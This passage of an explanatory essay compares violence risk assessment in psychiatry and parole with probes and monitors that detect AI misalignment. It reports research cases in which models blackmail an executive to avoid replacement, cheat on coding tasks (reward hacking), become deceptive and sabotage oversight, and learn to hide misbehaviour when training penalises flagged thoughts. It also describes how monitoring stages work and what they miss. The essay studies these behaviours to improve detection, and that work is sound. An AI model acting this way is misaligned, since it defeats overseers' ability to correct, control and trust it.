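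*Instruments for Short-Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment* (Väätäinen, Björkqvist and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine studies of short-term tools for adolescents in institutions. The Brøset checklist and two tools made for young people had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.95. The DASA, a similar checklist not designed for this age group, had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.69. The reviewers found too few studies to say which tool is best.

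The higher figures look better than the roughly 0.70 typical of forecasts over several years, but the task may also be easier. The review's definition of violence includes verbal threats and attacks on objects, which are also items on the Brøset checklist. If a patient threatens a nurse in the morning and again in the evening, the first threat adds to the checklist score and the second counts as the violence being predicted.

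A high AUC over 24 hours also doesn't prove that a checklist tracks change. Suppose ten patients spend 30 days on a ward. Between them they have twelve violent days, and one man accounts for ten of those. A nurse who scores this man 1 every day and everyone else 0 gets an AUC of 0.88 without knowing which days he will be violent. Violence is often concentrated like this. Douglas and Skeem cite a study in which the most violent 5% of patients accounted for 45% of the incidents. To find out whether a score tracks risk state, researchers have to compare a patient's violent days with the same patient's peaceful days. On that test, the nurse's unchanging scores would have an AUC of 0.5.

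### Reassessing 3,421 people on parole

*Reassessment improves prediction of criminal recidivism* (Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) had enough repeated measurements to study change directly. Case managers in New Zealand assessed 3,421 people on parole 68,667 times, or about 20 times each, using the 19-item Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry (DRAOR). According to *Psychometric Properties of a Risk Tool Across Indigenous Māori and European Samples*, six items cover stable risks, such as criminal friends and poor impulse control, and seven cover acute ones, such as substance abuse, anger and problems with housing. The other six cover strengths, such as social support. The case manager scores each item 0, 1 or 2.

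*Examining Trajectories of Change on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry* (Rieger, Perley-Robertson and Serin, 2024) describes the study by Lloyd and colleagues, in which case managers repeated the assessment every week, for about 18 weeks on average. Lloyd and colleagues then tried to predict who would reoffend in the one or two weeks after an assessment. The latest score improved on predictions from static factors and the person's first score, and it predicted better than an average of the earlier scores. For example, if a man's score had risen from 8 to 14 over two months, the 14 would predict reoffending better than the average would.

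A second study, of 966 high-risk men on parole in New Zealand, largely confirmed these results. *An Investigation of How Change in Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors*, a thesis on 966 high-risk men, also tested whether the amount of change mattered. Neither averages of several assessments nor measures of change clearly improved on the latest score.

The New Zealand results are good evidence that the DRAOR measures something that changes and that recent information predicts reoffending better than old information. They don't show that the items cause crime, because nobody changed a man's housing or drinking to test the effect. Some of the improvement in prediction could also come from case managers hearing about trouble that had already started. A case manager who hears that the police want to question a man may give him a higher score that week, and he may later be convicted of something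 he did before the assessment.

### When new information adds little

The same tool has had less success in Iowa, where Rieger and colleagues tested it on 11,412 people under supervision in the community. For returns to custody, including those for breaking supervision rules, the AUC was 0.67 with the first score and 0.69 with the latest, a difference that could be due to chance. For new crimes alone, the first score had an AUC of 0.61 and the latest score did not significantly predict them, but that test included only 28 people who had committed a new crime.

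Rieger and colleagues also found that differences between people accounted for about 84% of the variation in scores on the stable items and 60% on the acute ones. Even the items meant to capture risk state therefore mostly captured risk status. One likely reason is that Iowa's software fills in the previous scores automatically. Some officers also skipped reassessments, which left the old scores in place. The Iowa results may therefore show the effect of not updating scores rather than that updating is useless.

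Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, used official records, which don't depend on officers' diligence. They studied 59,676 people in Sweden, of whom 31% were reconvicted and 7% committed a violent offence. From these records they built OxMore, a tool that can recalculate a person's two-year risk every month for three years. It takes account of events such as a psychiatric admission, a head injury or a violent assault on the person. It also allows for the fact that people who have gone longer without offending are less likely to offend again. The formula has the same form as OxRec's:

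risk = 1 − exp(−H × exp(L))

H is a baseline that depends on how many months have passed without an offence. If H halves over two years and the sum of a person's weighted facts (L) stays the same, their risk falls from 20% to about 11%.

The researchers compared OxMore with two simpler versions on people from other parts of Sweden. The table gives the c-index, which resembles the AUC but also accounts for when people reoffend.

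| Facts about the person | Allows for offence-free time | C-index, violent offences | C-index, any offence | Calibration over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the time of the sentence | No | 0.73 | 0.69 | Poor |
| From the time of the sentence | Yes | 0.74 | 0.71 | Good |
| Updated (OxMore) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.72 | Good |

The simplest version was well calibrated at first but later gave probabilities that were much too high at every level of risk. Allowing for offence-free time corrected this but had little effect on the ranking, because everyone who has gone the same number of months without offending has the same H. Updating the facts raised the c-index by only 0.01.

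This agrees with the strong performance of the HCR-20's historical items on their own. But Swedish registers update facts such as employment only once a year and contain nothing about a person's friends or moods, so a tool with better current information might gain more. The clearest benefit in this study was that people who had stayed out of trouble no longer kept the high risk estimates they received at sentencing.

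### What stays fixed in a model and what varies

Researchers can use a model's activations to study both its lasting tendencies (risk status), which lie in its parameters, and its passing states (risk state), which appear in the activations. To study risk status, they give the same prompts to two models, or to one model before and after training, and compare the average activations. To study risk state, they track a single model's activations from one moment to the next. The version of Qwen that lied about Bird Labs only to enterprise customers shows why a developer might need both methods.

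Many of these studies look for a *direction*, a list of numbers as long as an activation that corresponds to some concept. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced the name "persona vectors" for directions that correspond to character traits, such as evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A researcher can measure how strongly a direction is present in an activation in the same way as a linear probe calculates its score. The researcher can also change the activation while the model is running, which is called *steering*:

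new activation = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and α is the strength of the change. A positive α adds the concept and a negative α removes some of it. Researchers can therefore use steering to test Kraemer's condition that changing a factor changes the outcome, which they can rarely do in studies of parolees.

### Persona features after harmful training

A model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can become malicious in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. When a user asked the version trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

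Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what the training had changed inside the model. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after the training and selected 1,000 features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled its misbehaviour most strongly. They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" because it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters.

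Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal.

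The rise in the toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from all the aligned ones. But Wang and colleagues had selected the feature partly because it rose in nine of the misaligned versions, so the separation is weaker evidence than it seems. They also call their study a fairly easy case, since they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and could readily produce it.

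Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the feature was clearly more active, but the model still scored 0% on the test of misaligned behaviour. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad health advice or 75% were insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could use such features as an early warning.

The feature gave early warning about the training data, because more of the same data led to misalignment. It is less clear whether it gave early warning about the model. Nobody showed that the models trained with 5% bad examples went on to misbehave, and if they never would, flagging them would be a false alarm. But a test of 44 prompts can easily miss a rare behaviour. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on this test while the feature was more active. Other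 tests found that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Desperation and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied changes within a conversation. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm". They found a direction for each word by averaging the activations for that emotion and subtracting the average for all emotions. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

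In one test, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. They also gave the model a coding task with a speed requirement that no honest solution could meet. The table shows how steering at 5% of the usual activation size changed the model's behaviour.

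| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

This is more direct evidence of causation than the parole studies can provide, because the researchers changed the activations while keeping the prompt and parameters the same. In one example where the model cheated after they increased the "desperate" activation, the text showed no clear signs of desperation, so a monitor looking for emotional language would have missed it.

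The experiment shows that this direction can cause blackmail, but not that it caused each case of blackmail in the runs without steering. Similarly, an experiment in which volunteers become aggressive after drinking doesn't prove that alcohol caused a particular assault. Blackmail disappeared when the researchers reduced the "desperate" signal, which is stronger evidence that the signal caused those cases, but steering might have prevented them in some other way.

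A causal factor can also be a poor target for treatment. Adding "calm" made the model more sycophantic in other tests. Adding a large amount of "angry" lowered the blackmail rate, but only because the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. A researcher who counted only blackmail would have mistaken the lower rate for an improvement.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the signal came before the behaviour by writing six versions of the blackmail prompt and running each 50 times. Activation of "desperate" just before the answer tended to be higher on the prompts that led to more blackmail. This is a real forecast because the measurement precedes the act, but with only six prompts, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The activations at that point are also identical in all 50 runs of a prompt,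 so they can't show which runs will end in blackmail.

A probe's result also depends on when the measurement is taken. The emotion directions mostly reflect the passage the model is reading or about to write, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting mood in the activations. In one transcript, "desperate" was highly active while the model planned its threat, then fell when the model answered a friendly email from the chief executive. A probe applied only at the end of this transcript could have missed the danger. Averaging over the whole transcript can also hide a short peak. If the score is 5 for 20 tokens and 0 for the other 1,980, the average is 0.05.

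### Signals that accompany reward hacking

Cheating on the coding task is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model games the score instead of doing the task. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, report an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking in open-weight models. They found it by comparing average activations on simple, invented examples of code.

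To check that the signal wasn't just a coincidence in the code, they then looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an AI system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire reports that probes for the signal work on data very different from their training examples and catch some cases that a monitor reading the chain of thought misses.

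The researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. At a base rate of 96%, flagging every run would be right 96% of the time. Their description of reward hacking also includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory, which many developers would consider less serious than stealing an answer key.

A probe for a signal that accompanies reward hacking detects the hacking but doesn't predict it. Detection can still be useful if the hacking takes time. Goodfire suggests pausing a run while the cheating is in progress, or repairing the faulty task that encouraged it. If an agent can do harm in a single step, such as emailing a password to a stranger, the developer would have to hold each action until the probe had scored it.

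An earlier warning may be possible. Sinha's probe predicted an agent's unsafe tool calls before the agent made them. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' coding transcripts, "desperate" became more active as the model's solutions failed, stayed high while it considered a shortcut, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. But the failed tests are also visible in the transcript, and a monitor that counted them might predict cheating just as well.

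A developer could test this by pausing many runs of the same task after the third failure, before any cheating had begun, and recording the activations. The developer would then let the runs continue and note which ones cheated. Every run would have the same number of failures at the pause, so counting failures would give an AUC of 0.5. A higher AUC for the probe would show that it could distinguish levels of risk among runs that had failed equally often. To show that the activations add predictive information beyond the text, the probe would also have to outperform a monitor given everything the model wrote before the pause.

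## What is done once someone or something is flagged

A tool can predict harm well without reducing it. A probe that picks out the runs most likely to cheat, for example, prevents cheating only if somebody then stops or changes those runs. Of the 1,000 discharged patients in the first section, 120 will become violent, and the hypothetical tool flags 84 of these along with 264 harmless patients. If treating everyone flagged stops one in five of the violent ones among them, it prevents violence by about 17 people. A measure that required no prediction, reached all 1,000 patients and stopped 15% of the violent ones would prevent violence by 18.

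To learn whether a risk tool reduces harm, researchers therefore have to compare places that use it with places that don't. *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (Florisse and Delespaul, 2020) found four published controlled studies of this kind. Two, by Abderhalden and colleagues (2008) and Van de Sande and colleagues (2011), reported less violence on acute psychiatric wards. The other two found no benefit.

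### Two ward trials with good results

Abderhalden and colleagues worked in German-speaking Switzerland and randomised whole wards, because nurses who used a checklist for one patient could hardly ignore it when treating another. They invited 86 wards, of which 62 declined. Four wards chosen at random used the checklist, and five others carried on as before. Another five wanted the checklist but refused randomisation, so the researchers studied them as a separate group. Each ward recorded incidents for three months before and after the change.

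Nurses scored every new patient twice a day for the first three days, using a Brøset checklist extended to include their overall impression of the risk. Each range of scores came with a frequency from earlier data, and the two highest also came with advice.

| Score | Patients who attack someone during the next shift | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | – |
| 4–6 | About 1 in 100 | – |
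| 7–9 | 1 in 10 | Discuss preventive measures from a printed list |
| 10–12 | 1 in 4 | Hold a team meeting about immediate measures |

The printed list ranged from a conversation or a walk outdoors to forced injections and physical restraint. The next table shows incidents per 100 patient-days before and after the change. Coercive measures include forced medication, restraint and seclusion (locking a patient alone in a room).

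| | Checklist wards | Control wards | Wards that chose the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe aggression | 1.33 → 0.78 | 1.12 → 0.95 | 0.83 → 0.40 |
| Physical attacks | 0.84 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.73 → 0.26 |
| Coercive measures | 2.40 → 1.75 | 1.09 → 1.20 | 1.43 → 0.57 |

The researchers' main result is that severe aggression fell by 41% on the wards using the checklist. It also fell by 15% on the control wards, so the fall attributable to the checklist is about 31%. The researchers reported a highly significant difference between the two groups, but the evidence looks weaker in a simple calculation that treats every incident as independent. That calculation gives a 95% interval from 56% fewer severe incidents to 6% more. For coercive measures, it gives a fall of 34%, with an interval from 6% to 54%. The true intervals are probably wider, because one patient may cause several incidents.

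The groups also differed from the start, with staff on all four checklist wards calling aggression a big or very big problem, compared with two of the five control wards. Wards that start from an unusually bad period tend to improve even without a checklist. The most severe incidents did not become rarer, perhaps because talking to a patient does little to prevent them.

Van de Sande and colleagues randomised four wards in Rotterdam, two to use a "Crisis Monitor" and two to serve as controls. The monitor combined the Brøset checklist with other rating scales. Nurses scored patients every day until discharge, and the ward team discussed the results daily. Aggressive incidents fell from 4.9 to 1.7 a week on the wards that used the monitor and rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9, on the control wards.

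Seclusions fell from 4.9 to 3.1 a week on the Crisis Monitor wards and from 3.3 to 2.5 on the control wards, but the difference between these falls could be due to chance. The effect on time in seclusion was clearer. Its share of all patient hours fell from 4.2% to 1.7% on the Crisis Monitor wards and from 3.8% to 2.7% on the control wards. The researchers suggest that daily scores helped staff notice when a secluded patient had calmed down. If so, the tool helped staff decide when to end a restriction as well as when to start one. However, the nurses who scored the patients also recorded the incidents, and they knew which group their ward was in. With only two wards in each group, one good ward manager could also account for much of the difference.

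### Trials without a benefit

Florisse and Delespaul tried the Crisis Monitor on a 22-bed ward elsewhere in the Netherlands. They compared the 26 weeks before staff started to learn it with 26 weeks once it had become routine. Aggression did not fall. The average length of a seclusion rose from 21 hours to 31, and the number of times staff gave involuntary medication rose from 75 to 86.

The researchers had expected nurses to respond to high scores with more one-to-one treatment meant to calm the patient, but the number of these treatments barely changed, from 26 to 25. The scoring took around 28 hours of staff time a week. To see where this time came from, the researchers gave nurses a device that prompted them at random moments to record what they were doing. The share of moments spent on administration rose from 26% to 33%, and the share spent alone with a patient fell from 30% to 24%.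 Those shifts could be due to chance, but the nurses also reported feeling significantly more stressed and less safe. The study had no control ward, so something else may have changed between the two periods.

Outpatient care gives staff fewer chances to step in. In *Risk assessment and shared care planning in out-patient forensic psychiatry*, Troquete, van den Brink and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned Dutch case managers, each with their whole caseload, to two groups. One group assessed risk at every formal review of a client's care plan, using a structured tool, START (Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability), and planned the care with the client. The other group continued as usual, with occasional assessments. According to Florisse and Delespaul, the trial found no effect on violent or criminal behaviour.

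In a pilot study, 27% of clients had been violent or broken the law within six months. To detect a fall to 18%, which they considered statistically small but clinically relevant, Troquete and colleagues needed at least 340 clients in each group. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many, so the null result doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. In a thesis on the trial, Troquete notes that clinicians commonly use such tools to decide who needs which treatment, although there is very limited support for using them to prevent violence.

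START had a much better result among inpatients. *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* describes a five-year trial in eight Danish forensic units that started using the tool at different times. Staff used mechanical restraint, such as belts, 82% less often while START was in use. Staff decide when to use restraint, so this could mean that patients were calmer or that staff had become more reluctant to restrain them. Patients also had a 36% lower risk of higher Brøset scores, which makes it more likely that they were calmer. But the result comes from only 50 patients, whom the researchers included because they had shown some aggression.

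A systematic review by Viljoen and colleagues (2018) called for more research, and Florisse and Delespaul describe the evidence on risk tools as inconclusive.

### Why a score alone may change nothing

A score can prevent an attack only if somebody acts on it and the action works. *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score* (Kaunomäki, Jokela and colleagues, 2017) reports that ward staff constantly worry that nobody will use the results of their assessments.

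Even modest losses at each step leave a small overall effect. Florisse and Delespaul cite a sensitivity of 63% for the Brøset checklist. Suppose staff act on 60% of high scores and their action prevents 30% of the attacks that would have followed. Using the checklist would then prevent about 11% of all attacks (0.63 × 0.60 × 0.30). Most ward trials are far too small to detect a reduction of that size. Doubling the share of attacks that the action prevents would double the benefit, whereas raising the checklist's sensitivity to 100% would increase it only to 18%.

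This is why a linked plan matters. The Swiss nurses had a list of measures and a rule for when to discuss them, but the researchers did not record which measures the nurses took. The benefit may have come from the scores, the list or the habit of thinking about violence twice a day.

Some safety measures don't depend on flagging anyone. *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards* (Bowers, James and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial of Safewards, a programme of ten changes to how whole wards work, on 31 English wards. In shifts where any incident occurred, Safewards wards had 15% fewer conflict events than control wards (confidence interval 6% to 24%). AI developers have such measures too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) includes keeping models in sandboxes during research. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do even if no probe flags it.

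### How a successful response makes a warning look wrong

If a flagged patient receives treatment and commits no violence, the record looks the same whether the treatment worked or the patient was never dangerous. A correct warning can therefore count as a false alarm. The table uses the same 1,000 discharged patients to show what a researcher would record if flagged patients received treatments of different strengths.

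| | No treatment | Treatment stops half of the violent patients | Treatment stops 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who become violent | 84 of 348 (24%) | 42 of 348 (12%) | 19 of 348 (5.5%) |
| Unflagged patients who become violent | 36 of 652 (5.5%) | 36 of 652 (5.5%) | 36 of 652 (5.5%) |
| Apparent sensitivity | 70% | 54% | 35% |

In the last column, flagged and unflagged patients are equally likely to become violent. A researcher would conclude that the tool was useless, although staff had used it to find 65 people whose violence they then prevented. If a patient is detained, the researcher can't observe whether they would have become violent if released.

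The distortion gets worse if someone uses these data to build the next tool. Suppose nurses always watch patients who make threats and so prevent most of their attacks. Threats will seem harmless in the hospital's records, and a new formula fitted to those records will give threats little weight. Nurses who trust the formula will stop watching these patients, and the attacks will return.

A response can also make a warning look more accurate than it was. Parole officers who watch high-risk people more closely will discover more of their offences. *Association between short-term structured risk assessment outcomes and seclusion* (van de Sande, Noorthoorn and colleagues, 2013) concluded that the Brøset checklist and a second scale helped to identify patients at high risk of seclusion. But if the staff who decide on seclusion can see the scores, a high score may be one of their reasons, and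 the scores' measured accuracy then partly reflects how closely staff follow them.

Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording every response and its date, then comparing patients who had the same score but received different responses. This comparison is imperfect because staff may have intervened with the patients who worried them for reasons the score left out. A ward could avoid this by choosing at random which high-risk patients to help, but leaving the others without help would be hard to justify.

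AI developers face the same problem. If a flag stops an agent's session and the developer records the session as "no harm occurred", a probe trained on that label will learn to ignore the pattern that triggered the flag. But a developer can pause the real session and let several copies of it continue in a sandbox without interference. If seven of ten copies go on to steal a password, the warning was probably right, even though the real session did no damage. The sandbox has to imitate the real tools and data well enough that the agent behaves as it would have outside.

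### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

The harm from a wrong flag and the chance of correcting the mistake both depend on what is done in response. The table compares common responses.

| Response | Cost if the flag was wrong | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Observe a patient more closely | Staff time, less privacy | Yes |
| Treat the patient | Side effects, and distress if the treatment is forced | Partly |
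| Warn a potential victim | Broken confidentiality, fear | No |
| Detain the person | Lost liberty, the stigma of a "high risk" label | Only by release, which does not restore the lost time |
| Review a model's session | Reviewer's time, less privacy for the user | Yes |
| Pause the task | Delay | Usually |
| Reroute the request to a more limited model | A worse answer | Yes |
| Retrain the model | Computing costs, possible new faults | Yes, if the developer keeps the old version |
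| Withhold the release | Lost income, users wait for a better model | Yes, apart from the delay |

A more burdensome response calls for a higher threshold, so a weak signal may justify only the actions near the top of either half of the table. The Swiss wards, for example, asked for a discussion at a risk of 1 in 10 and a team meeting at 1 in 4. Courts also have intermediate options. Monahan describes laws in many American states that let a court order someone to accept treatment while living in the community.

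A murder in California made warning a potential victim a legal matter. In 1969 a student told his therapist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists have a duty to protect someone their patient seriously threatens. *Risky Business* points out that trying to have a dangerous patient detained may not fulfil this duty.

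Warning a potential victim doesn't take away anyone's liberty, but the therapist can't retract the warning, and a patient who learns of it may stop talking openly. The therapist also has to know whom to warn, and a FoVOx score of 25% doesn't identify a potential victim.

Professionals don't always recommend the mildest response that would work. *Risky Business* cites research in which the possibility of a lawsuit led them to recommend more secure placements than the predictions alone supported.

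When a model is flagged, the mildest response is often to hold a single action. A developer should hold actions that are hard to reverse, such as emails, payments and deletions, but can let the agent keep reading files while a reviewer looks at the flag.

OpenAI has also used some of the more disruptive responses in the table. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a report that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company had taken down a popular internal model for further testing, even though this slowed its work. These decisions show that a developer will sometimes accept serious delays, but they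 don't show that a probe score alone would lead it to do so.

The nearest equivalent to a Tarasoff warning would be to call the owner of a computer system while an agent is breaking into it. Public disclosure helps other developers and policymakers prepare, but it usually comes too late to protect anyone affected by the incident. For example, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) came with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

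### OpenAI's staged monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with staged responses. It monitors how models behave when used inside the company and is meant to let staff step in before an incident escalates.

1. Activation probes screen the models' activity.
2. A reviewing model examines whatever the probes flag, along with a random 5% of what they don't flag.
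3. An investigative agent looks more deeply into the cases that the reviewer passes on.
4. A further automated investigation follows where necessary, and people decide how to respond.

This order runs the least compute-intensive check first and reserves human attention, the scarcest resource, for the end. A false alarm from a probe only leads to a review by another model, so the probes can use a fairly low threshold as long as the later stages remove most of the false alarms.

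The random 5% also gives the reviewer a chance to find harm that the probes miss, and OpenAI can use it to estimate how often the probes miss harm. These sessions may make up most of the reviewer's work. If the probes flagged 1% of 10 million sessions, the reviewer would receive 100,000 flagged sessions and 495,000 unflagged ones. Each harmful session that the probes missed would have only a 5% chance of review, so the sample is much more useful for measuring misses than for catching them.

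OpenAI tested the system on recorded incidents. It detected 79.6% of them at the most urgent alert level and 91.4% at the broadest. The difference matters because an agent can do damage within minutes, so an alert that waits in a queue may come too late to stop it. Like arrest records, recorded incidents include only what somebody noticed, and the system may detect less of the misbehaviour that escaped notice. The percentages also don't show how many harmless sessions reach a human investigator or how much harm the alerts prevent.

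Training a model until the alarms stop can teach it to conceal its misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found this when the company penalised "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought, and OpenAI keeps individual monitoring results out of training rewards for this reason. Psychiatric patients likewise have a good reason to keep quiet about violent thoughts if they expect to be locked up for admitting them. The MacArthur researchers could promise their patients confidentiality. For a model, the developer can instead repair the faulty task that encouraged the misbehaviour, as Goodfire suggests, without rewarding the model for a lower detector score.

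## How a flag should be validated

OpenAI tested its monitoring system on incidents from its own records. Developers of violence risk tools also start with cases they already have, and a tool usually does worse on new cases, as COVR did.

### From building a tool to using it

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a guide to judging prediction tools, distinguishes three kinds of test by where the cases come from. *Apparent performance* is accuracy on the same cases the developers used to build the tool, and it can be worthless as evidence. Suppose a developer trains a linear probe on 200 texts, each with an activation of 5,000 numbers, and labels the texts "honest" or "deceptive" by tossing a coin. Because the probe has far more weights than there are texts, it can almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly. The apparent AUC would then be 1, but the AUC on new texts would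 be 0.5.

*Internal validation* holds back some of the original cases for testing. Commonly, the developer divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The coin-toss probe would fail here. But the results are unreliable if information from the test cases leaks into training. If the 200 texts are ten versions each of 20 stories, a random split will put versions of the same story in both the training and test sets, and the probe may only be recognising stories. Picking the layer that scores best on the test cases also leaks information.

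*External validation* tests a tool on cases that weren't used to build it, ideally from another hospital, country or source of text. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this when they trained probes on FIBS and tested them on agents in SHADE-Arena.

The final stage is prospective use. The developer fixes the tool, the threshold and the definition of the outcome, then scores new cases before anyone knows how they will turn out. Many violence studies instead score old files whose outcomes are already on record. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) covers 104 samples, of which 46 were prospective, 53 were retrospective and 5 were unclear.

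### What PROBAST looks for

PROBAST is a healthcare checklist for deciding how far to trust a study of a prediction tool. The 2019 version had 20 questions, and the 2025 update has 16 on how researchers built a tool and 18 on how they tested it. Both cover four domains. The table's middle column follows the summary in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the checklist, and the last column extends each domain to probes.

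| Domain | What assessors check | How a probe study could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Where the cases came from and whether they are representative | The harmless examples are all tidy instructions, unlike real messages |
| Predictors | How researchers defined the inputs, and whether these are available when the tool is needed | The activations come from after the harmful act, but the probe is meant to give a warning |
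| Outcome | How and when researchers established what happened | The person who labels a case has seen its probe score |
| Analysis | Sample size, missing data, leakage and overfitting | The researchers choose the best layer on the test cases |

In the 2019 version, a single answer of "no" or "probably no" gives a domain a high risk of bias, and one such domain gives the whole study that rating. This strictness is partly why 49 of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed were rated at high risk of bias. The rating means that a study's accuracy figures could be too high or too low, but it doesn't prove that they are.

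### When the authors test their own tool

Singh and colleagues found that tools look better in studies by their own designers than in independent ones. They compared *diagnostic odds ratios*, which are the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. At a false-positive rate of 30%, tools with these ratios would flag 73% and 57% of the people who later offend.

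The difference is less certain than it looks. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08) once the researchers adjusted for offence type, ethnicity and age. They also found no clear difference when they counted only high-risk people as flagged, instead of those at moderate or high risk. Of three earlier reviews, one found an authorship effect and two did not. But the VRAG's designers wrote one of those two, and designers of other tools supervised the thesis that contained the other.

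Singh and colleagues suggest several explanations. Designers may train their assessors better, follow the manual more closely and test the tool on the kind of people it was meant for. They may also leave disappointing results unpublished. If better training explains the difference, the higher figure is accurate for the tool at its best, but unpublished failures would make it misleading. In either case, a hospital that can't match the designers' training should expect the lower figure.

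Readers often couldn't tell that a study's authors had an interest in the result. Designers or translators of a tool took part in 25 of the studies. None of these papers disclosed it, although six of the 16 journals asked authors to declare conflicts of interest. Fazel himself later helped develop OxRec and led its Dutch test.

Developers of probes usually test their own work too, and an outside check has already changed one prominent result. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their linear probe, often called the Apollo probe, caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the original paper described using the average score of each answer. When they followed the original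 paper's description, sensitivity on one test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. This looks like a simple coding mistake, but people check disappointing results more carefully than good ones, and outsiders have less reason to hope that a probe does well.

### Experts who think they know who hired them

A scorer's interests can also affect individual scores. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two established risk tools. All the experts read the same files on four offenders, but the researchers led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

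Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the difference was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* cites evidence of a smaller effect even on tools made up only of static factors, such as the number of previous offences, where every assessor should reach the same score. It suggests keeping evaluators from learning who referred the case.

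AI developers often use another model, an AI judge, to label which answers are lies or which actions are harmful. The experiment on forensic experts doesn't show that AI judges favor one side, but a developer could test for this in the same way. The developer would give the judge each transcript twice, once with a note that the probe had flagged it and once with a note that it had not. If the labels changed, they would partly reflect the probe's result, and the probe's measured accuracy would be too high. It is safest to leave such notes out when the judge labels transcripts.

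AI judges and automatically generated labels can be wrong for other reasons. In one widely used test, a model is labeled as lying if it answers an exam question correctly in a neutral setting but wrongly in a harmful context. When Cooney and colleagues had another model recheck the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, the results conflicted with 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. Flaws in the exam seem to be part of the cause, since the same check suggested that nearly a third of the questions had a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

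A second judge's agreement is not enough to validate a flag, because both judges may be applying the same flawed rules. In BashArena, the judge used by Hollinsworth and colleagues marked at least one step as sabotage in 7% to 24% of honest episodes, depending on the agent. They rechecked 41 of these labels with a second model, and also with the first judge after giving it the agent's reasoning. Each recheck upheld at least 95% of them. The mistaken labels probably came from the shared labelling rules, which counted deleting any rule that blocked network traffic as weakening the firewall, even if the block was part of the assigned task. These labels did not affect the probes' results, because the researchers counted every step of an honest episode as harmless.

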